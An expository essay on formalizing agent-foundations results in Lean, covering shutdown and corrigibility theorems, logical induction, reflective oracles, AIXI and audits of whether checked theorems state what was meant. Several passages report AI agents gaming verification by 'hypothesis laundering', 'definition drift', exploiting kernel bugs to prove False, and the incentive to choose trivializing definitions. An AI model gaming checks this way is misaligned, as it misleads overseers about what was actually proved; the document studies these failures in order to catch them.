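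The obvious repair is to make the set of off states part of the description of the world. U₂ then penalizes sabotage, but the theorem needs another hypothesis, because an action that the human approves could break the switch. The conclusion about U₄ already has this problem. Suppose the task is to bake a cake and one of the other measures is how much flour is left. The assistant waits and the human approves, but baking the cake uses flour, so U₄ drops below 0.

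The same paper has an impossibility theorem about agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward. The environments it covers have a shutdown action, another action that replaces all later rewards with a high constant, and catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. According to the theorem, no single reward function satisfies all five of the usual requirements for corrigibility across these environments. Anyone formalizing this in Lean would first have to settle the order of "for all" and "there is", because the reward function is part of the environment in the theorem's setup but varies in its conclusion. They would also have to decide how to represent a human's request to shut down and the agent's successors, which the requirements mention but the theorem's list of elements omits.

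Other models of shutdown give different theorems. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the robot has four moves, including blocking and causing its own shutdown, and its payoff is how well it satisfies human preferences. The paper gives up two of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, completeness and continuity. Incomplete preferences leave some options unranked, and non-Archimedean utilities violate continuity because no amount of a minor benefit makes up for a major harm. Mathlib has partial and lexicographic orders, so giving up these axioms is no obstacle in Lean. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading informal and formal presentations of the problem support fears of catastrophe, which a proof of any one theorem can't answer.

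Quantilizers should also be easy to formalize. Manifund's *formalizing mathematical ai safety research in lean*, a funding proposal, lists them among the older MIRI work that its author might formalize. A quantilizer takes a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and chooses at random among the best fraction q of them. The basic theorem is that its expected harm, however harm is measured, is at most 1/q times that of an ordinary action. With q = 1%, the expected harm is at most 100 times as high. The proof is one line, since the quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before.

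One result from Kosoy's research programme has a long proof but needs only finite definitions to state. Kosoy looks for efficient programs that predict the next letter of a sequence and provably make a limited number of mistakes. One way to describe a word is to interleave shorter words, so that abc, AB and 1234 give aA1bB2c. Another is to copy letters from one evenly spaced set of positions to a later one. She has a predictor whose number of mistakes grows with the size of the shortest description by copying. She proved that for words of length n, this size is at most on the order of n^(1/3) times that of the shortest description by interleaving, and asked whether the exponent could be lower. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* proves that the best exponent is 1/4. The statement uses only words, progressions and finite graphs, and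 Lean has checked all of the paper's own argument.

### World models and causal graphs

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that does well under many changes to its environment must, in a sense, have a causal model of it. In Levine's version, an experimenter repeatedly changes the environment, tells the agent about each change and observes its policy. If the agent's regret (the gap between its result and the best possible one) is at most δ each time, the observed policies determine an approximate causal model of everything relevant to its utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does. The theorem holds for almost all environments of a certain kind. It doesn't establish that the agent represents the model internally.

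The proof works by finding the points where the agent's choice changes. Suppose treatment A works only for patients without a hidden condition and cures 90% of them, while B works only for patients who have it. The experimenter varies the share of patients with the condition and sees the agent switch from A to B at 60%. At that point the agent must consider the treatments equally good, so 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × b, where b is the agent's implicit estimate of B's cure rate among patients with the condition. Solving for b gives 60%.

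A formal version needs these definitions:

- a causal network, meaning a directed graph without cycles in which each variable has a probability table that depends on its parents
- nodes for the agent's decision and its utility
- interventions, which replace a variable's value by a function of it or hide an observation from the agent
- policies and regret
- "almost all", meaning all choices of the probabilities outside a set of measure zero

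Mathlib has graphs, finite probability and Lebesgue measure, but somebody would have to define causal networks and interventions. The measure theory is simple because the exceptions are ties and exact cancellations, which are polynomial equations in the probabilities. A polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. The proof would have to show that the polynomial in each equation isn't zero everywhere, a step that is easy to skip on paper.

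The companion theorem by Richens, Everitt and David Abel may be easier to formalize because it needs no causal graphs. It concerns an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals made up of n steps. According to Levine, one can extract the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy with an error on the order of 1/√n, even if the agent usually fails. Formalizing the theorem would require defining a Markov decision process (an environment whose next state depends only on the current state and the action), goals with several steps, and the probability of achieving them. A Lean library for reinforcement learning already defines Markov decision processes.

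*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) includes Lean proofs of related theorems, which give conditions under which a method for training neural networks recovers the variables behind its observations. The Lean code has no `sorry`, but it adds axioms for standard results that were not found in Mathlib in a suitable form, such as the Mazur–Ulam theorem on distance-preserving maps and facts about Hermite polynomials. Lean has checked the reasoning from these axioms but not the axioms themselves, so a reader has to compare each one with the textbook theorem it stands for. Mathlib defines Hermite polynomials, but the proof may need facts about them that Mathlib lacks.

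Levine's open problem MAIS-02 is to find a version of the Richens–Everitt theorem with a limited number of experiments, each showing only one action sampled from the agent's policy. This would require a new proof and concentration inequalities, which bound how far an average of random samples is likely to be from its expected value.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent can be sure that its variables are functions of the other's. Suppose X is the first half of a thousand tosses of a biased coin and Y is the second half. The bias is a *natural latent* for X and Y because it approximately meets two conditions:

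- *Mediation.* For someone who knows the bias, X says nothing about Y.
- *Redundancy.* For someone who has seen X, Y says almost nothing more about the bias, and vice versa.

The errors in these conditions are the conditional mutual informations I(X;Y|Λ), I(Λ;X|Y) and I(Λ;Y|X), where Λ is a latent variable. I(A;B|C) measures how much A reveals about B to someone who already knows C. A *deterministic* natural latent is a function of the observations that either X or Y alone nearly determines.

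Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an ordinary natural latent exists, a deterministic one does too, with comparable errors. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof in 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step that nobody could repair. In August 2026 David Lorell published a Lean proof of this statement:

> There is a number C such that, for any X and Y that take finitely many values, some function of X and Y has total error at most C times the total error of every latent Λ.

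The constant C in the failed proof was 9. In *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, Lorell reports that the Lean proof gave 1771, which commenters reduced to 698 and then to 96. One commenter has a Lean proof that C must be at least 1.948. The size matters because Lorell expects a nearly optimal proof to show why the theorem is true, which the first Lean proof doesn't.

The proof adds the errors together. A commenter would have preferred a deterministic latent whose mediation error is no larger than Λ's, with only the redundancy error growing by a constant factor. The AI model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability q. Let Λ reveal X with probability λ and otherwise stay blank. Its redundancy error is λh(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q. A constant function reveals nothing, so its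 mediation error is larger than Λ's. Every other function has a redundancy error of at least h(q), which is 1/λ times Λ's. Because λ can be arbitrarily small, no constant factor is enough.

Another contributor then proved a bound for any number of observables. The first version assumed a weaker kind of redundancy than intended, in which one can recover the latent from all but one of the observables rather than from any single one. The contributor noticed this and extended the proof.

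Formalizing these theorems didn't require measure theory because the observables take finitely many values. It required only entropy and mutual information, which a Lean project on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem in combinatorics had already developed. The original guarantee about translating between two agents' variables needs the same definitions, so formalizing the finite case should be quite feasible.

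### Infra-Bayesian learning

A Bayesian agent can learn about its environment only if it considers the true environment possible from the start. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reinforcement learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true environment (nLab, *infra-Bayesianism*). In this theory, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result over that set.

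For example, suppose a bet costs $4 and pays $10 if a coin lands heads, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.6. In the worst case it expects to lose $1, so it declines. A Bayesian who treats all values in this range as equally likely expects to gain 50 cents and accepts.

The sets are closed and convex, meaning they contain their boundaries and all mixtures of their members. Statisticians call them credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that infra-Bayesianism adds an offset. Its basic objects, called a-measures, consist of a probabilistic part and this offset, which records what the agent's plan would have earned in situations that did not occur. Without the offset, an agent that always looks at the worst case might abandon a good plan halfway through.

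The central theorems are about learnability. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some policy does almost as well as possible on every hypothesis in the class, given enough time. Many simple classes are not learnable. For example, if either of two doors might hide a fatal trap, no policy can find out which one does without risking the trap. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* introduces environments, policies, regret, traps and learnability for ordinary reinforcement learning before generalizing them, and a Lean library could follow the same order.

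With finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, a-measures are lists of numbers, and Mathlib has the theory of convex sets. Learnability involves unlimited time, so formalizing it also requires probability measures on infinite histories and a notion of closeness between them. Mathlib has both, but somebody would have to define a-measures, worst-case regret and learnability.

In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says the goal of her research programme is to prove that methods of aligning AI systems work under clearly stated assumptions. Formalizing such proofs would require a larger library.

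### The logical induction criterion in Lean

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces a market in logical sentences. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of one half. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit while a slow process proves more and more theorems. The main theorem is that some algorithm computes such prices.

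A draft in Lean could look like this:

```lean
structure DeductiveProcess where
  proved : ℕ → List Sentence
  grows : ∀ n, proved n ⊆ proved (n + 1)
  comp : Computable proved

inductive Amount
  | price (φ : Sentence) (day : ℕ)
  | const (q : ℚ)
  | add (a b : Amount)
  | mul (a b : Amount)
  | max (a b : Amount)
  | inv (a : Amount)        -- stands for 1 / max(1, a)

abbrev Market := ℕ → Sentence → ℚ
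abbrev Trader := ℕ → List (Sentence × Amount)

def profit (P : Market) (T : Trader) (w : World) (n : ℕ) : ℚ :=
  ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1),
    ((T i).map fun (φ, a) => a.eval P * (w.value φ - P i φ)).sum

def Exploits (T : Trader) (P : Market) (D : DeductiveProcess) : Prop :=
  let profits := {x | ∃ n w, Plausible w (D.proved n) ∧ x = profit P T w n}
  BddBelow profits ∧ ¬ BddAbove profits

def LogicalInductor (P : Market) (D : DeductiveProcess) : Prop :=
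  ∀ T, PolyTime T → NoForesight T → ¬ Exploits T P D

theorem exists_logicalInductor (D : DeductiveProcess) :
  ∃ P, Computable₂ P ∧ PricesBetween0And1 P ∧ LogicalInductor P D := sorry
```

Each day the trader lists sentences and how many shares of each to buy, with negative numbers for sales. An `Amount` is a formula for the number of shares, and it may depend on current and past prices. For example, a trader might buy max(0, 0.6 − price) shares of φ every day. If the price stays at 0.5, it buys a tenth of a share each day. Once the process has proved φ, each day's purchase is worth 5 cents more than it cost, and the profit grows without limit.

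| Name | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `Sentence` | a sentence of arithmetic | in the Foundation library |
| `Computable` | some program computes it | in Mathlib, but sentences need number codes that it can use |
| `BddBelow`, `BddAbove` | bounded below, bounded above | in Mathlib |
| `Amount.eval` | the value of an amount at given prices | missing, a few lines |
| `World`, `Plausible` | an assignment of true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence proved so far true | missing, short |
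| `NoForesight` | a trade uses no prices from later days | missing, a few lines |
| `PricesBetween0And1` | all prices are between 0 and 1 | missing, one line |
| `PolyTime` | a Turing machine writes out the trade for day n in time polynomial in n | Mathlib defines polynomial time, but the version for traders is missing |

Several tempting simplifications would change the theorem or make it false.

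*Using only the true world.* `Exploits` quantifies over every world that the theorems so far haven't ruled out. If it used only the actual truth values, the trader above, with 0.6 replaced by a number just below 1, would exploit any market that didn't raise the price of every true sentence to 1. These sentences include truths of arithmetic that PA can't prove, and no computable market can raise the price of every arithmetic truth to 1.

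Without the time limit on traders, no computable market would satisfy the criterion. A trader with unlimited time could run the market's program in advance to find out whether the sentence "the market's price for this sentence on day n is below one half" is true. It would then buy one share if the sentence is true or sell one if it is false, gaining at least 50 cents either way. If it waits until the process has settled this sentence before betting on the next, it never risks more than a dollar. With the time limit, the market can take longer to compute its prices than any trader has to predict them.

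A formal definition of `PolyTime` could set the wrong time limit. Complexity theorists usually measure time relative to the length of the input, and the number n has only about log n digits. `PolyTime` has to allow time polynomial in n itself, for instance by writing n as a row of n marks. Mathlib's `evaln` function runs a program with a limit, but it limits the size of the numbers that appear, not the number of steps. A definition based on `evaln` would compile but describe a different set of traders.

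If any computable trade were allowed, a trader could buy one share when the price is below one half and sell one otherwise. Whatever the price, the trader would gain at least 50 cents that day in some world. The operations in `Amount` prevent this because they are all continuous, so a small change in price leads to a small change in the amount.

The existence proof also relies on continuity. If a trader's demand for several sentences depends continuously on their prices, then adding each sentence's demand to its price, and raising results below 0 to 0 and lowering results above 1 to 1, gives a continuous map from the cube of possible prices to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some list of prices unchanged. At these prices the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world. The prices may not be rational,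 so the algorithm searches for rational prices close enough that the trader can gain at most a tiny amount, which shrinks each day. To handle all traders at once, the algorithm merges them into a single trader in which each has a limited budget.

The proof uses polynomial time only to make a list that contains every permitted trader. A good plan would be to prove in Lean, without any complexity theory, that for *any* computable list of traders there is a computable market that none of them exploits. The original theorem then follows because a program can list all polynomial-time traders, for example by running every Turing machine with every polynomial time limit.

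### Reflective oracles

A program can't in general predict another program that predicts it in turn. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle takes questions about whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program can toss coins and consult the same oracle. If the probability of a 1 is above p, the oracle answers yes. If the probability of a 0 is above 1 − p, it answers no. In all other cases it may answer at random.

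Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. No fixed answer would be right. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half of the time, which is consistent with the oracle's definition. The theorem is that a single oracle can satisfy this definition for all programs and all probability thresholds p simultaneously. Agents with such an oracle can reason about opponents as powerful as themselves.

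A formal version must define programs that toss coins and consult an oracle with random answers. It must also define the probability of each output and state the two rules. Mathlib defines computation with an oracle, but only for oracles whose answers are fixed.

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps whose values are sets, because the rules sometimes allow a range of answers. There are infinitely many questions, so the original proof uses an infinite-dimensional version. A Lean proof could avoid this by applying the finite-dimensional version to the first n questions, with arbitrary answers to the rest. For each n, the oracles that follow the rules on the first n questions then form a nonempty closed set, and by compactness some oracle is in all of these sets. Mathlib has the compactness theorem this step needs, but it long lacked Brouwer's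 theorem, from which Kakutani's follows by approximation. Isabelle and HOL Light both have Brouwer's theorem.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering all programs that could have produced it. Its prior M assigns to a string x the probability that a universal machine prints output starting with x when coin tosses determine its program. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance, so they get more weight. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a similar prior over environments.

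A program may stop printing after x, so the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of x. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls a function that allows this a semimeasure, and a measure if the sum always equals the probability of x. One can approximate the semimeasure M from below by running more programs for longer, but no program can compute it.

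A formal definition of M needs semimeasures, a universal machine that only adds to its output, and functions that can be approximated from below. None of these is standard in Mathlib, though it does have a universal program for computable functions. Elliot Catt and Michael Norrish mechanized the basic theory of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string, in another proof assistant, HOL4, in 2021.

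The main theorem is that if some program generates the true probabilities μ, then M's predictions converge to those of μ. Most of the proof uses only the fact that M gives μ some fixed weight w, so that M(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every x, and doesn't involve computation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how far one prediction is from another, has an expected total over all time steps of at most log(1/w). If w is 1/1000, the total is at most about 6.9, however long the sequence, so the errors must approach zero. One could state and prove this in Lean now for a weighted average of any list of hypotheses, since Mathlib has both the divergence and the required probability theory.

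Theorems about how uncomputable these objects are would need more care. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) compares four versions of Solomonoff's prior: M itself, M rescaled so that no probability is lost, a version that discards programs which stop printing, and that version rescaled. For predicting the next letter, only the first two are limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that approach the right answer without ever indicating that they have reached it. A Lean theorem about "Solomonoff's prior" therefore has to specify which version it uses. The algorithm in *Logical Induction* already provides a computable relative of these priors, since it approximates a probability distribution that gives at least a fixed fraction of the weight that M gives.

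### What learning-theory libraries cost

Lean libraries for neighbouring subjects give an idea of the work involved. Shangtong Zhang's library proves that two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Q-learning and linear temporal-difference learning, converge with probability 1. Zhang, in *RL Theory in Lean*, lists what he had to build first:

- Markov chains, and the probability of their infinite paths
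- the existence of a unique long-run distribution for suitable chains, and the speed at which they approach it
- the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which shows that certain noisy sequences settle down
- a general theory of algorithms that take small random steps towards a solution

*From Agents to Axioms* describes FormalSLT, a library for statistical learning theory, which studies how well a rule learned from a sample works on new data. AI agents wrote the library in a run of about 62 hours in May 2026. It has 20,080 lines and 412 theorems, or about 49 lines per theorem. The agents submitted 67 changes, and 60 were accepted. Another such library, *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, has 21,522 lines and 354 theorems. While building it, people and AI systems also had to correct a 2024 paper's treatment of which sets have a well-defined probability. Formalizing infra-Bayesian learning and the world-model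 theorems could raise similar questions, because authors often skip them in written proofs.

Some of this work is duplicated. *Updates* (2026) presents the ArtificialTheorems library, which has its own proof of the Robbins–Siegmund theorem. It also covers proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster most for reporting honest probabilities.

Libraries also need upkeep. AI agents maintain the 211 projects in Ilin's Lean Pool archive, which contain 3.2 million lines of Lean and include Gödel's incompleteness theorems and provability logic. When the archive moved from a preliminary release of Lean 4.34.0 to the final one, 97 of 191 projects stopped compiling, and agents had to repair them.

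On these figures, a 20,000-line library for causal networks or logical induction would be an ordinary project. None of the missing libraries would take as much work as the 96,000 lines that Duclaux and colleagues needed to bound the computation that checks a proof, because none of these theorems depends on the exact length of proofs inside arithmetic.

### Questions without an agreed statement

Many of the field's questions don't yet have a theorem to formalize. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent that is part of its environment should consider actions it won't take. If the agent is a fixed program, asking what would happen if it acted differently means asking what would follow if a mathematical fact were false, and in ordinary logic a false statement implies every statement. Levine asks for definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs that researchers could use to measure them. He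 notes that an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify both, since many combinations of a goal and a model of the world lead to the same behaviour. Researchers also don't agree on what it means for an AI system to be safe. According to the proposal on Manifund, the field currently lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. The proposal asked for between $7,000 and $30,000 and had attracted no offers.

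An automated prover can't start on questions like these, because without a formal statement the kernel has nothing to compare a proof with.

An AI system could propose the definitions too, but a successful proof wouldn't show that they are good ones. In the off-switch game, for example, the definition of a working switch made the theorem about the switch very easy to prove, and a system that gets credit for proofs would have a strong incentive to choose such a definition.

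Provers can help test a proposed definition. Under the Manifund proposal, each definition would come with short lemmas that should hold if the definition is right, such as "a switch with a cut wire doesn't work". If the prover refutes any of these lemmas, the definition is wrong, but a definition may still be wrong in a way that nobody thought to check even if the prover proves them all.

Logical induction shows what it takes to turn an informal question into a formal statement. Researchers had a list of properties they wanted from probabilities for unproved sentences, such as that an agent should trust its own future beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues then found a single criterion, stated in terms of traders and prices, that implies these properties. A prover could have derived the properties from the criterion, but only after someone had thought of describing a reasoner as a market.

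## Whether a checked theorem says what was meant

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the formal definitions. People usually care about an informal claim, such as "two FairBots cooperate", which the kernel never sees. A formal theorem can fail to match it in several ways:

- A definition doesn't capture the intended concept.
- Someone added a hypothesis or left one out.
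- Nothing satisfies all the hypotheses at once, so the theorem is true but never applies.

### Faulty FairBot theorems that Lean accepts

The next three theorems have complete proofs that use no axioms. In the first, "provable" simply means "true":

```lean
def Provable (p : Prop) : Prop := p

theorem not_exploited (fair opp : Prop) (h : fair ↔ Provable opp) :
    fair → opp := h.mp
```

Here `fair` stands for "FairBot cooperates" and `opp` for "the opponent cooperates". The theorem is that nobody can exploit FairBot. The real version depends on PA proving only true statements, which this definition makes automatic. Unlike the real FairBot, this one would also cooperate with an agent that cooperates exactly if PA is consistent. For two copies of FairBot, the conditions are a ↔ b and b ↔ a, which mutual defection satisfies as well as mutual cooperation, so nobody could prove from them that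 the copies cooperate.

The second theorem has contradictory assumptions:

```lean
theorem fairbots_cooperate (box : Prop → Prop)
    (sound : ∀ p, box p → p)
    (loeb : ∀ p, (box p → p) → p)
    (a b : Prop) (ha : a ↔ box b) (hb : b ↔ box a) : a ∧ b :=
  (loeb False (sound False)).elim
```

The hypothesis `sound` means that everything provable is true. `loeb` looks like Löb's theorem, but "PA proves" is missing before both □p → p and p. By `sound`, □p → p holds for every p, so by `loeb` every p is true, including `False`. The proof never uses `ha` and `hb`, which describe the two agents, and the same argument would also prove that both defect.

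In the third theorem, the proof search is an unexplained oracle:

```lean
inductive Action | C | D

theorem fairbot_cooperates (Sentence : Type) (search : Sentence → Bool)
    (selfCoop : Sentence) (finds : search selfCoop = true) :
    (if search selfCoop then Action.C else Action.D) = Action.C :=
  if_pos finds
```

Nothing here connects `search` with proofs, so it could return `true` for every sentence, which would turn FairBot into CooperateBot. The hypothesis `finds` is the fact that Löb's theorem is supposed to establish.

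AI agents that write Lean code are prone to this last mistake. In *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026), Wei, Zheng and colleagues call it "hypothesis laundering" when an agent can't prove something and so adds it as a hypothesis, and "definition drift" when the agent does the same inside a definition. *A Formally Verified Library of Mathematical Finance in Lean 4* (2026) lists eleven results where the textbook's conclusion is a field of a structure, so anyone who supplies the structure has already supplied the conclusion.

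Lean's conventions can also give a definition an unintended meaning. *ProofVMM* (2026) points out that Lean's functions return default values outside their usual domain, so the minimum of an empty set of natural numbers is 0. Suppose someone defines the proof length of a sentence as the length of its shortest proof, and has a bounded FairBot cooperate if the proof length of "my opponent cooperates" is at most k. A sentence with no proof then has proof length 0, so the bot cooperates with DefectBot.

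A bad definition matters only if the theorem's statement depends on it. In November 2026 a critic examined a Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis, a set of 175,187 machine-written files with no accompanying paper. He found that a predicate meant to express a geometric condition was simply `True`, and concluded that the archive proved only a tautology. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that the final theorem has the intended statement and depends only on Lean's standard axioms. A trivial definition used only inside a proof is harmless because the kernel still checks that the steps lead to the stated conclusion, but `Provable` does harm because it occurs in the statement.

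### What audits found in 2026

Venturim, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *What Has Actually Been Proved?*, tested a tool called LeanTrail on three Lean projects, each based on a published paper. Together, the papers contain 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems. For each one, LeanTrail retrieves up to 20 candidates from the Lean code, and a language model assesses whether any is equivalent to the paper's version or only partly matches it. A separate program checks whether the Lean proof depends on a `sorry` and doesn't pass its result to the model. A mistake by the model can therefore mislabel a statement but can't make an unfinished proof count as finished.

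Two annotators worked out the correct answers by hand. Only 35 of the 98 items had a Lean counterpart, and 23 of those 35 were partial matches. In one theorem, for example, the paper requires a single constant that works for all sets of numbers, while the Lean version lets the constant depend on the set. These projects were unfinished, and a narrower version may sometimes have been a deliberate choice, so the two-thirds rate of partial matches is not an estimate of how often finished formalizations go wrong.

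LeanTrail classified 91.8% of items correctly with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. Both models correctly classified all 63 items without a Lean counterpart, which raised their overall accuracy. On the other 35 items, accuracy was only about 77% with Gemini and 79% with GPT-6 Sol. Gemini sometimes mistook a partial match for a full one, and about 18% of the items it reported as fully formalized were not. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it recognized only about half of the seven items that were fully formalized. Running each model three times and taking a majority vote didn't help, since most errors recurred in every run.

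In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 201 main results from 173 Lean projects that OpenAI published with its mathematical manuscripts. Their tool starts from a theorem's statement and collects every definition it depends on, but not the proofs. They added statements from Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture to make a benchmark of 501 statements. The benchmark's labels are provisional judgments by models. They haven't yet reported how many statements differ from the originals or how accurate their AI reviewer is.

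They do describe one mismatch in detail. A manuscript proves that a certain two-dimensional complex (a shape made by gluing triangles together) exists. The Lean theorem reads `theorem main : MainStatement`, which doesn't by itself show what was proved. The tool picked out the 24 of the project's 4,550 declarations that give this statement its meaning, and none of them requires the complex to be two-dimensional. OpenAI's documentation mentions the omission, but an AI reviewer with access to the whole project still reported that the theorem matched the manuscript.

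*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) gives better estimates of how often mismatches occur. Mei and Douglas checked 617 pairs of informal and formal statements from six research-level projects, and experts reviewed the pairs that their method flagged. The experts confirmed defects in 205 pairs, a third of the total. The error was in the translation in 184 of these and in the original statement in the other 21. The true number may be higher, because nobody reviewed the pairs that passed.

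Mei and Douglas also tested judges on three collections with known answers. When GPT-5.5 judged alone, 4% to 16% of the statements it accepted were wrong. Adding mechanical checks reduced this to 2% to 9%, but the combined method flagged 15% to 45% of the correct statements. One check, which evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points, found a false bound that every language model had accepted because the Lean version faithfully translated the false claim.

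Another of their checks replaces a theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary proposition and tests whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the hypotheses are probably contradictory, as in the second FairBot theorem. All the judges had accepted a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integral, a function from optics, but this check found a fault in it. The source lists the zeros by increasing absolute value, but the Lean version required their real parts to increase, which is impossible.

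People make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 statements by hand and reviewed them carefully. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of the formalizations. They also found missing assumptions, mostly trivial, in another seven of the original papers. The FormalConjectures collection has 3,604 statements and has needed 511 corrections.

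AI agents seem worse at writing accurate statements than at finding errors in them. On *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a test of autoformalization, the best system's code compiled in 61.8% of cases but fully matched the intended mathematics in only 11.2%. According to *AI4SLT* (2026), three wrong statements in a library for statistical learning theory survived an AI agent's repeated self-review until people constructed counterexamples. By contrast, human auditors found nothing to correct in the textbook and paper formalizations in *M2F* (2026). This is less reassuring because Browning and colleagues missed mistakes in their own review.

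### Remedies and what they miss

The table shows which checks would reveal the fault in each of the three FairBot theorems.

| Check | Provability as truth | Contradictory assumptions | Search as an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom report | no | no | no |
| Arbitrary conclusion | no | yes | no |
| Tracing hypotheses to the source | no | only if someone notices the missing words | yes |
| Reading the definitions | yes | no | yes, since `search` has none |
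| Testing known outcomes | yes | yes | yes |

An axiom report takes little effort to run and reliably finds a `sorry` or an added axiom. *From Agents to Axioms* made one a condition for accepting any machine-written change to its library. But an axiom report doesn't check a theorem's hypotheses or what its definitions mean, and it can be trusted only if the kernel works. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes four soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed in 2026, all found with the help of AI. An OpenAI agent used one of them to write two different proofs of `False`. Checking a proof with a second, independent kernel guards against such bugs, but not against a theorem that states the wrong thing.

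**Tracing hypotheses.** Wei and colleagues keep a record for every hypothesis in a main theorem and every field in a project's own definitions. Each one has to fit one of four descriptions:

- It appears in the source, and the record gives the quotation and page.
- The source implies it. For example, "has a covariance matrix" implies a finite second moment.
- Lean's encoding requires it, and the record explains why. "Implicit in book" is not an acceptable reason.
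- It has no basis in the source. The agents then try to remove it, and a person decides if they can't.

Garg's similar rule is to search the paper for an extra hypothesis and then try to derive it from the paper's model. Wei and colleagues also ask whether all the hypotheses can hold together, but an AI agent judges this and doesn't have to give an example that satisfies them. Tracing also can't reveal a mistake that is already in the source.

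**A short list of trusted definitions**, like the ten of Duclaux and colleagues, makes it feasible to read everything that gives a theorem its meaning. Shen and colleagues can generate such a list automatically, and half of the OpenAI theorems depend on 17 or fewer declarations from their own project. The generated lists leave out Mathlib's definitions, so a reader has to know what those mean, including their default values. The reader also has to judge whether the listed definitions are right.

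Mei and Douglas have one model translate the Lean statement into English without seeing the comments, and another compare the translation with the source. The faulty theorem about the Fresnel integral passed this test because its English translation sounded right. Two people can also write the Lean statement separately and prove the versions equivalent. They should compare the definitions rather than the finished theorems, because any two theorems that have been proved are logically equivalent. If one person defined `Provable` as truth and the other as provability in PA, they could not prove that the two definitions agree on every sentence.

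**Testing known outcomes** works on all three FairBot theorems. FairBot should cooperate with itself and defect against DefectBot. The first outcome can't be proved when provability is treated as truth, and the second can't be proved when `search` is arbitrary. Both can be proved from the contradictory assumptions, but so can the false claim that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the tests have to include attempts to prove something false.

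The best way to rule out contradictory hypotheses is to construct an object that satisfies them. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), a geometry paper with a Lean proof, notes that its definitions could be empty. Constructing the known examples in Lean would rule this out, but nobody has done so. The software benchmark *Vero* (2026) accepts a machine-checked proof that a specification can't be satisfied, so an agent that finds such a specification can submit the proof instead of a workaround.

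Leaving a necessary hypothesis out of a theorem often makes it false, so an automated prover will tend to get stuck. *AI4SLT* recommends treating a persistent `sorry` as a reason to recheck the statement. Adding an unnecessary hypothesis makes a theorem easier to prove, so the prover will tend to succeed with no sign of a problem, and people have to look for the extra hypothesis.

### When the definitions are in dispute

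Most of these checks compare a Lean statement with its source. If the source has a bad definition, a perfect translation reproduces it. In the off-switch game, the paper's own definition makes every switch count as working, so tracing hypotheses to the paper would not reveal the problem. It also would not help with the continuity axiom behind Li's claims about alignment.

Such a flaw is easier to notice in ordinary mathematics. Groups and manifolds have thousands of known examples and theorems, and a wrong Lean definition soon conflicts with some of them. Corrigibility has few agreed examples and hardly any established theorems. Mathematicians can also be vague, and Browning and colleagues found papers that use terms such as "Fourier transform" and "solution" of a differential equation without making clear which of several standard meanings applies. They were able to settle the matter by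 asking the authors. A researcher who proves a theorem about corrigibility can likewise explain which definition was intended, but others may still deny that that definition describes corrigibility.

Agent foundations is more exposed to the risk that a checked theorem doesn't say what was meant, but mainly in its theorems about goals, correction and shutdown. Provability in PA, modal logic, lotteries and finite games have standard definitions. Researchers agree on what FairBot is, for example, even if they disagree about whether it resembles any real system.

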